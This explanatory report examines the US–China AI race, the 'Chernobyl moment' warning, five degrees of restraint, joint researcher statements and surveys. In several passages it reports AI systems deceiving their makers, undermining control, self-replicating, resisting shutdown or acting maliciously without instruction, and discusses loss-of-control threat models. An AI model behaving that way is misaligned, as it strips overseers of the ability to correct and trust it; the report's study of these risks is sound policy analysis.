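# The US–China AI rivalry and the fear of a "Chernobyl moment": do researchers in both countries see a case for restraint?

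## The rivalry, the warning and the meanings of restraint

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China, and officials in both countries see a lead in AI as a source of economic and military strength. Some researchers taking part in this competition fear that it will end in an accident or attack serious enough to turn the world against AI. In June 2026 Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a conference in Beijing that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) was among the first articles to report the remark, which spread through the press in several languages. Whether researchers in the two countries see a case for restraint depends on which disaster they have in mind and how much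 restraint they mean.

### Who builds frontier models, and with what

In the United States the main developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu and Tencent. Senior people from the last four shared a stage in Beijing in January 2026 (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). One of them, Yao Shunyu of Tencent, used to work at OpenAI. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, but very few of those are at the frontier.

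A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that a single model can handle a wide variety of tasks, from writing code to answering questions about chemistry. A model stops counting as frontier when better ones appear. Other writers define frontier models by danger. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) quotes a version that covers models with capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The two definitions can pick out different models. A model that led the field two years ago may no longer be among the most capable but still be able to help somebody break into a hospital's network, and a rule that applied only to the most capable models would not cover it.

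Superintelligence is AI that is more advanced than frontier systems and far beyond human ability in most fields. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used the word for advanced AI in general, so an official who speaks of "superintelligence" may mean systems that already exist.

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run these models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that carried out 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years for a run of that size, while a hundred thousand such chips working at full efficiency would need about twelve days. The need for so many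 chips limits the number of competitors, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts at a few companies, each capable of a frontier run once or twice a year.

US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers have had to work around the shortage, both in hardware and in the design of their models. Governments can stop chips at a border, but finished models are much harder to contain. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters set during training, and anyone can then run or alter the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such a release as irreversible and notes that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Chinese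 companies have won many of their users with open models. That may be changing for the country's most advanced models, though the evidence is thin because it comes from one anonymous source. The source, at a leading Chinese developer, told the magazine *Wired* that security worries are one reason these models are no longer released with open weights, a claim that *USA e Cina si combattono su tutto, tranne che sul rischio IA* (Bai, 2026) repeats.

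### How the competition came to be called a race

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) say that China's top leaders began paying close attention to AI that year, and that policy has since swung between control and growth as the leaders' view of China's technical and economic position changed. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI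 Action Plan*. Within days Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai (Geopolitechs, 2025), and his government issued its own action plan on global AI governance.

People disagree about how far the label describes a fact and how far it helped create one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to the industry insiders who sat on the 2021 commission. Yet the Chinese plan of 2017 was real, and despite the talk of cooperation in 2025, Xi Jinping has since announced a plan for China to become the world's top AI provider, according to CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*. Whatever its origin, the label matters because of the race dynamic, in which each competitor is under pressure to be less cautious because it expects the others to be. That expectation is enough to create the pressure,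 even without ill will on either side.

### What a "Chernobyl moment" would be

Casper did not explain his comparison, as the Slovenian report *Znanstvenike skrbi, da se bo ponovil Černobil* (2026) notes before offering two meanings of its own: a catastrophe that the technology causes and a blow to public opinion that stops its spread. Bai focuses almost entirely on public opinion, saying that a single public disaster could permanently end society's consent to AI. Bai also mentions that Will Knight of *Wired* was the only journalist in the room, so the many retellings go back to one reporter and cannot settle which event Casper had in mind.

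A Chernobyl moment is an AI disaster grave and visible enough to cause mass harm, a lasting loss of public trust in the technology, or both. Either can happen without the other. If an AI-assisted attack on a power grid killed many people, the public might blame the attackers and keep using AI. A widely watched failure with few victims might damage the industry more than a worse one that nobody saw.

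The fear of mass harm and the fear of lost trust also give people different reasons to act. Mass harm is a reason for caution whatever one thinks of AI companies. Loss of trust gives the companies themselves a reason, since misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). But someone who fears mainly for the technology's reputation could protect it by hiding accidents as well as by preventing them. Soviet officials tried to hide the Chernobyl accident in 1986 until alarms went off at a Swedish power station. A shared fear of a Chernobyl moment is therefore weaker evidence of a shared wish for openness than it looks.

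Casper belongs to the writing group of that report, a synthesis of research whose advisory panel has members from over 30 countries and international organisations (the published list names China but not the United States). Its classes of risk are a reasonable guide to what a disaster might be. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as the effect on jobs. Systemic risks build up slowly, so the word "moment" does not suit them. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, which are better treated separately. That leaves malicious use, unreliable systems and loss of control as three routes to a disaster.

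Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. It dominated the talk in Beijing, where the chief worry was that AI would reduce the skill needed for cyberattacks and increase their possible scale. The evidence of misuse risk is already fairly solid. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations, and that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. A 2026 article in Futurism claims that tech leaders now regard a Chernobyl-style crisis as inevitable, but the dangers it lists show only that such a crisis is possible.

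An AI system can fail without an attacker because its makers built it badly or its operators made mistakes, as happened at Chernobyl. CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) made this comparison three years before the Beijing conference. It described how a flawed reactor and a series of operator errors caused the disaster, while the superpowers' arms race drew attention away from more ordinary dangers. Most of the 2026 coverage uses the comparison less exactly, applying it to an attack rather than an accident.

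Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. Several stricter definitions exist, and they differ on how severe the outcome must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2026 Safety Report reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it limits the term to catastrophes. The Safety Report found in February 2026 that current systems cannot cause loss of control by that standard. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that they would first have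 to become much better at long-term planning, concealment and resisting shutdown. The article also mentions recent cases of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, acting maliciously and without instruction. Those cases can count as loss of control in the everyday sense but fall far short of the report's definition, so two experts who disagree over whether it has "already happened" may only be using different definitions.

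After a real disaster, outsiders might not know how it happened or whether AI was involved. Futurism cites an American strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed more than 160 people, after which the US military refused to say whether it had used AI to help plan the strike.

### Five degrees of restraint

Restraint is any deliberate limit on building or using advanced AI. The term covers such different measures that it is of little use unless writers specify which they mean. Most proposals fall into one of five degrees of restraint.

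| Degree | What the parties would do | What would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Tell each other promptly when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm | All building and all use |
| Shared testing standards | Test models for the same dangers by comparable methods | Building and release, unless a separate rule attaches consequences to a failed test |
| Limits on particular uses | Keep AI out of named tasks, or keep dangerous capabilities away from the public | Work on more capable models |
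| Slower pace | Delay, space out or cap large training runs and releases | Development, with more time between steps |
| Moratorium | Stop building a defined class of system, for a fixed time or until agreed conditions hold | Everything outside that class |

Proposals often combine these degrees of restraint. Thorbecke argues in a column that the two countries should slow the race and open direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. The channels would be worth opening even if the race didn't slow. Lin Yun, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whom Bai quotes, argues for common technical standards in areas where sharing lowers the risk for everybody without exposing sensitive operational details. Such standards wouldn't require anyone to build less. The *Singapore Consensus* sets research priorities that would make them workable, including tests for worst-case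 misuse in which the tester deliberately retrains an open-weight model to do harm. It also calls for clear "red lines" for AI systems that might undermine human control. A red line can belong to any of the last four degrees, depending on what has to happen when a model crosses it.

The regime in *Domestic frontier AI regulation* also includes several degrees of restraint. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests, and only those who accepted this oversight would get the scarce chips. Notification alone would not slow developers down, but the power to withhold chips could. The most restrictive position is that of a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people, including researchers, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

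Measures further down the table generally require more sacrifice. A company can report an accident without falling behind, but it loses ground if it halts a training run and its rival secretly continues. Verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the other keeps an agreement, therefore matters far more for a moratorium than for a telephone line. The order is only approximate. An honest developer loses almost nothing under a ban on AI help with biological weapons, while a government might lose more from a joint test that revealed what a military system can do than from a month's delay.

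Whether researchers favour restraint depends on how much restraint is meant. Someone who wants a hotline but no pause can say they favour restraint, and so can someone who wants all work on superintelligence to stop. In Bai's account, Casper's precedent was the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union found ways to contain the nuclear threat while they kept enlarging their arsenals. Restraint of that kind is compatible with building AI as fast as before. A researcher may also support a slower pace if the other country joins but oppose it if only their own would slow down. Export controls limit what a rival can build without requiring the country that imposes them to slow down, so an American who supports them does not necessarily favour restraint at home.

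Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, and their relative weight varies from point to point. Public statements show what people are willing to endorse when their employers and governments are listening. Surveys include researchers who never give speeches, but the results depend heavily on who replies and which degree of restraint the question describes. Incidents with AI systems show what can go wrong but provide little evidence of how people would react to something far worse. The closest substitute for that evidence is the history of Chernobyl, which involved a different technology and political system. Game-theoretic models and role-playing exercises are used to study when restraint would benefit the players, but the results depend on assumptions about those players. What experts in each country believe about the other's intentions bears on those assumptions, even if the beliefs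 are false. Conduct is harder to fake than speech, but a laboratory that delays a model may be acting from caution, a shortage of chips or commercial calculation. Diplomacy includes Track 1 talks between governments and Track 2 talks between experts with no official mandate, whose agreements do not bind any state. Technical proposals for verification can establish that a promise would be checkable, but not whether either government would make it.

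## What researchers in both countries have said in public

### The Beijing conference of June 2026

The conference that Casper addressed was the eighth annual meeting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed non-profit laboratory. It brought together more than 200 experts and 40 company founders and executives on 12 and 13 June, according to Liu (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*. The opening speakers were optimistic. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, expected humans and AI to understand each other better over time, and predicted that machines would do everything by 2050 or sooner. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), said the method would be central to building autonomous AI that improves itself. Two years earlier, BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, had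 signed a statement that AI should not be allowed to improve itself without human approval.

The source for these fears is Will Knight's report in *Wired*. Bai calls Knight the only journalist present, which may be true of the sessions on risk but not of the whole event, because a Chinese state news site had a reporter taking photographs at the opening. Casper took part by video, and it is unclear how much of what he said was to the audience, because Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026) places at least some of his remarks in a conversation with *Wired*.

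In Bai's fuller version of the quotation, Casper said that the need to avoid a Chernobyl moment was one of the few things on which nearly everyone in AI agrees. That is probably right, but it commits people to little, since even a developer who opposes every limit on AI wants to avoid a catastrophe. The reason he gave is more useful. He said that AI is a global technology with global benefits and harms, and that new capabilities tend to spread. If they do, one laboratory that holds back can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but cannot prevent it.

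Lin Yun of Shanghai Jiao Tong University predicted that AI would give hackers the advantage in the short run but strengthen cyber defences in the long run. If he is right, a delay before release would be very useful, because defenders could use the time to repair their systems. The published accounts do not report Lin asking for a delay. He favours common standards, and thought they would be easier to write if countries understood the risks in similar ways.

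The unnamed Chinese developer who cited security as a reason for no longer publishing the most advanced models came closer to describing actual restraint. Bai mentions the remark alongside Anthropic's decision not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because of what it could do to operating systems and browsers. Both decisions limit who can use a model without stopping anyone from building the next one. Semafor carried Casper's warning in an item mostly about growth, which reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department and that Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of its stock listing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do.

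### The texts that people in both countries signed

Scientists from the two countries had been signing joint warnings for almost three years by then. The longest series comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which four computer scientists founded in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell in Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists many of the signatories with their employers, so readers can see who in China signed which statement.

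The first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, produced an appeal so general that almost any government could accept it. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes its central sentence, which calls for coordinated action on research and governance to keep "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from endangering humanity.

The second, in Beijing in March 2024, was far more specific. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories named five things that AI must not do:

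- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines

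To enforce these lines, they proposed that governments register models and training runs above a threshold of compute or capability, and that a country's access to global markets depend on whether its rules pass an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, and would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

How much this would restrain developers depends on what evidence a regulator accepts. The signatories allowed for careful testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Companies already do careful testing in some form, so a rule that required only that would leave most development unaffected. Nobody can currently prove mathematically that a large language model will never deceive its makers, so a regulator who insisted on such a proof would in effect impose a moratorium.

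The published list for Beijing names 25 people, 13 of whom work in China. They include Zhang Peng, the founder and chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. This contrasts with the usual picture that American laboratories worry about AI's risks and Chinese ones do not, though it may only reflect whom the organisers could persuade to attend a meeting in Beijing.

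Sam Bowman, an Anthropic employee, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, both signed the next IDAIS statement, in Venice in September 2024. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* kept the Beijing red lines and said that developers should demonstrate to their own national authorities that their systems would stay within them. It also called for international agreements for emergencies and more money for research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants addressed deception, writing that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They asked for compulsory safety tests, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that an international body could check.

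The subject changed again at the fifth meeting, in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a declaration mainly about criminals and terrorists. Its signatories expected that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have now, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They wanted states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve how they test them. They said the cyber problem should serve as a warning of "broader" challenges, including loss of control.

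This is less restrictive than the Beijing position, and the change may well be sensible. Both governments stand to lose from a hospital network failure or a homemade pathogen, whatever they think about superintelligence. A policy commentary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy likewise describes misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation between the two countries. Reporters heard similar fears at the BAAI conference, days after Tsinghua published its account of London.

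Other texts go further. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which warned that people would find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI and urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) lists ten Nobel prize winners among the signatories, as well as founders and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A month later, the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

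| Text | What the signatories asked for | Signatories who work in China |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of the Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Moratorium: six months without developing models larger than GPT-4 | Huang Tiejun (BAAI, Peking University) |
| International Dialogues, Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance; no definite limit | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Zhang Hongjiang (BAAI) |
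| International Dialogues, Beijing, March 2024 | Limits on five kinds of capability or behaviour, with registration and audits | 13 people, among them the head of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance |
| International Dialogues, Venice, September 2024 | Proof of safety to national authorities; emergency agreements | 12 people, among them Zhipu's chief scientist |
| International Dialogues, Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory testing and monitoring; red lines that others can check | Participants included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan (Tsinghua) and Zhou Bowen (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
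| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibition on developing superintelligence | Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, by Zeng's account |
| International Dialogues, London, 2026 | Safeguards and tests against cyber and biological misuse | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, among others |

### Zeng Yi and Xue Lan on Capitol Hill

A signature doesn't show which part of a text mattered to the signatory, but two of the Chinese signatories explained their views at some length on 30 April 2026, when US senator Bernie Sanders invited them to a discussion on Capitol Hill with Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

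Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, said that he and Xue had both joined the superintelligence statement. He joined, he said, because there is still no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to avoid a catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. He also argued that perfect safety may be impossible even in principle, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed in the 1930s that mathematics cannot be the complete and mechanically decidable system David Hilbert had hoped for.

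That argument shows less than it seems to, because results of this type only rule out a general method for deciding whether every possible program will ever do something dangerous. They leave open the possibility of proving that one particular program is safe, if its designers built it with such a proof in mind. Zeng himself stated the argument cautiously, and his practical advice to get as much safety as possible before moving to more capable systems doesn't depend on it.

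Zeng told Sanders that he is not against powerful AI either, and he disagreed with Krueger's darker picture of the future. His institute sorted the threats from AI into 94 classes and found that each had a counterpart in human behaviour, so he concluded that AI had learned its harmful behaviour from human data. He therefore thinks a superintelligence might be "super altruistic" if people first became kinder, including to other animals. An earlier paper on red lines by Zeng, Guan and colleagues also describes outcomes ranging from unprecedented human flourishing to catastrophe. Zeng wants a stop because he thinks the current design is bad, and he would presumably lift it for a better one.

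Xue Lan, a scholar of science policy, was much more modest in his remarks and did not repeat the call for a prohibition. He said international efforts so far have been fragmented because the risks are uncertain, technology moves faster than rules, and rivalry keeps the major AI powers apart. He thought the United States and China could work together on safety standards, technology and protocols, and could help poorer countries gain access to AI. He described Chinese regulation as quick and provisional, with frequent updates and few heavy punishments except when the public is in clear danger, and he admitted that it has weaknesses.

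So two people who signed the same demand for a ban gave quite different accounts of what should happen next. Although Xue signed it, his own words don't support counting him simply as a supporter of a moratorium.

The event drew sharp criticism in the United States. Fox News accused Sanders of getting too close to Chinese officials, and *The Washington Post* called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Their objections were about China's role, and none of them addressed what Zeng said about the technology.

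### The alarm of September 2026, and the people it did not convince

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among those companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke describes a week of mounting fear in Silicon Valley, which Beijing dismissed as "fearmongering".

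Many Chinese engineers were not impressed either. The engineers Lin describes in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (2026) regarded the American panic as hypocrisy and the fear of losing control as an American problem. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reported that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories considered the apocalypse a worry for people who were further ahead. They said that their own models trailed the American ones by months or more and that the technology was too immature to threaten anybody's existence.

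This is a reasonable claim about one's own models but a weak argument against the American warnings, because the people with the most capable systems would be the first to see a new danger. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab made this point to Mint, and added that Chinese researchers don't have the same habit of studying how their work affects society. If she is right, part of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers have been able to observe, and it should shrink as Chinese models catch up.

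*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the heads of Chinese laboratories were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement a very plain idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which would explain why they can discuss self-improvement as an engineering goal without much fear of its consequences.

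Zhipu's plan weakens the case for treating signatures as evidence of conduct, because the company's chief executive signed the Beijing red line against AI that improves itself. The plan doesn't strictly break that promise, since the red line allows self-improvement with explicit human approval and assistance, and a company that starts a training run has presumably approved it. But a limit with such a broad exception will not slow down a company that wants to go ahead.

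Another Chinese objection is more philosophical. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), who writes for a security research centre at Tsinghua, asks why experts agree that AI may threaten humanity, sign a declaration and then go home to compete. A truly existential threat should unite people. Dong answers that "AI risk is constructed". Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast and radiation, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction which AI danger is the greatest, so each party picks the definition that suits it. In Dong's view, Americans stress existential risk from frontier models because this makes their own companies indispensable, while Europeans stress ethics, where they have regulatory experience. China describes safety as a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies, too, emphasise whatever sort of safety research they are good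 at.

Much of this is convincing as a description of how people argue, but the inference from failed cooperation is not, because the race dynamic can drive competitors on even when they all believe in a common danger. A person's interest in a claim also doesn't make the claim false. Dong concedes as much, writing that practical safeguards and solid technical research remain necessary however people define the risk. Dong recommends letting different systems of governance compete and learn from each other instead of seeking a single global agreement. That would suit incident reports and shared tests, but it would be of little use for a moratorium, which fails if one system permits what the others forbid.

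Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known scientific sceptic in the United States. He has long argued that fears of machines taking over are exaggerated, and that open models are safer because many people can examine and repair them and no small group of companies controls them. Xue Lan expressed a related concern in Washington, although he was not discussing open models. He said it would be frightening if a few countries and companies held the most powerful tool and everyone else had nothing.

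The safety of open release depends largely on whether defenders or attackers make faster use of a published model. Openness helps with ordinary software because someone who finds a flaw can repair it for everyone, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do that because the release is irreversible. If Lin Yun is right that attackers gain first, open release is most dangerous in the next few years and easier to justify afterwards. None of this affects the argument about concentrated power, which supporters of closed models have to answer separately.

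### How much these statements can prove

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears about AI safety: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Statements by Chinese scientists are relevant to the claim that China won't slow down, but it is easy to read too much into them.

The signatories volunteered or the organisers chose them, so the statements show that some serious people hold a view, but not what share of researchers do. Several people appear in more than one of the seven documents in the table, so these do not represent seven separate groups reaching the same conclusion. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang signed at each of the first three Dialogues. Yao and Zhang signed again in London, and Zeng and Xue were the Chinese participants in the discussion on Capitol Hill.

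Chinese scholars also speak within political limits. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a study of three prominent scientists and their writings, explains how to allow for this. Experts in China will generally not voice beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and sometimes a well-known person repeats a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not settled on a position, experts have a good deal of freedom within their own field, so what they choose to say is some guide to what they think. Logogram also cautions that some experts may talk about safety in order to belong to a global class of far-sighted thinkers, especially if their interest in the subject is recent and slight.

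Huang Tiejun wrote about machines that surpass the human brain in 2015 and about the security risks of AGI in 2021, before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. His early interest counts in his favor, but his arguments are weaker. Logogram finds the 2021 paper, which he wrote with six others, muddled in places. The paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then calls this extremely difficult in the next paragraph. His views on restraint are also mixed. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but in 2025, without retracting his support, he said that one should not blunt a spear for being too sharp but build stronger shields. BAAI, which he chairs, has not produced much safety research.

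Zhou Bowen took up the subject later, but his institution, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done more, including some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. He argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. The third scientist, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary. He meant that nobody could explain neural networks or make them reliable, and at the time he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to make weapons.

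Another test is whether a statement goes beyond what the state says. Warnings about loss of control no longer do. China's cyberspace regulator wrote in 2025 that AI might one day compete with humanity for control, Mint reports. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language of its kind from so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs. A Chinese professor who now warns that AI could escape human control takes no political risk, so the warning alone is weak evidence of what the professor privately believes. But *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and in September the official line was still to catch up. The few Chinese signatories of the 2023 pause letter and the superintelligence statement asked for something the state has not, so their signatures are better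 evidence of a real wish for restraint than any number of warnings.

American sceptics sometimes suspect that Chinese scientists' public statements about AI risk are staged for foreigners, or that China is not having this discussion at all. Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was no parallel discussion of the risks in China. Logogram replies that most of the statements it examined were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and that many were speeches given with no foreigners present and not promoted abroad. Such statements would be a very poor way to influence Western opinion. Whatever their motives, these scientists are among the most authoritative voices Chinese readers hear on the subject, so they help shape public opinion, which the Party has to take into account.

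This reply works better for the speeches than for the joint statements, which are written with foreign readers in mind. But the statements also have a domestic effect. After the Beijing and Shanghai Dialogues, the scientists presented their text to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and the organisers say the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. Some of the same circle have since built the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China.

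The usual objection to what American AI company staff say, whether alarming or reassuring, is that they have a commercial interest. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. Transformer points out how well that story serves the companies that tell it. A call to slow down can also serve them, because a laboratory near the front loses less than those behind it if everyone stops, and warnings about a product's power advertise it. Amodei's essay is open to this suspicion in a way that Coxon's resignation is not, since Coxon gave up his job to speak out.

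Chinese companies also have products to sell, so their reassuring remarks about safety deserve as much skepticism as those from companies in San Francisco. Zhang Bo, for example, is chief scientist of RealAI, an AI security company. When Western experts toured Chinese laboratories in May 2026, one of them wrote in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the people they met were doing their best to make a good impression. *The Beijing News* quoted an unnamed participant who called the visit a chance to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

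## What surveys of researchers show

Surveys can show whether the signatories are typical of researchers. Among researchers in general, a large minority would like AI to develop more slowly, and about as many would like it to develop faster. The views of researchers in China are much less clear, because the surveys that cover them are several years old and include few people who work on AI.

### The AI Impacts surveys

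The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although 2,778 people took part in AI Impacts' own 2023 survey.

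Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian financial site, describes how AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, five conferences and one journal. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. Frontier companies publish less and less at such venues, so their staff are probably under-represented. The results are therefore a better guide to the views of the research community at large than to those of the people who build frontier models.

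AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that each person who completed the survey was asked two questions about outcomes of this kind, and that the four wordings used in 2023 all had medians of 5% or 10%, so the figures do not depend on a single strange question. The worry also predates ChatGPT. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median researcher in the 2016 survey gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These numbers are not reliable forecasts, since there are no past cases from which to calculate them, but they do show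 that a researcher who takes catastrophe seriously is not unusual.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey split almost evenly on restraint. Asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9%. Researchers who fear catastrophe don't always prefer a slower pace. Even if everyone who chose a slower pace belonged to the half who saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, about a third of that half did not choose one.

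The question about pace also covered the whole world, so the answers can't show who would accept a slowdown by one country alone. The option closest to a moratorium was "much slower", and the answers suggest that those who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence hold a minority view among their colleagues, though the survey did not ask about that proposal.

The signatories seem more typical of researchers when they talk about misuse. Around 70% of respondents thought the risk of dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a very powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Even more (83%) were concerned about false information, including deepfakes. The London declaration of 2026, which emphasizes criminals and terrorists, is closer to this ranking than the earlier red line against self-improvement.

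### Later and smaller polls

These answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the incidents and alarm of 2026. More recent polls are much weaker. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and a further third found it somewhat plausible. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points, so this poll can't show that support for a slowdown has grown since 2024.

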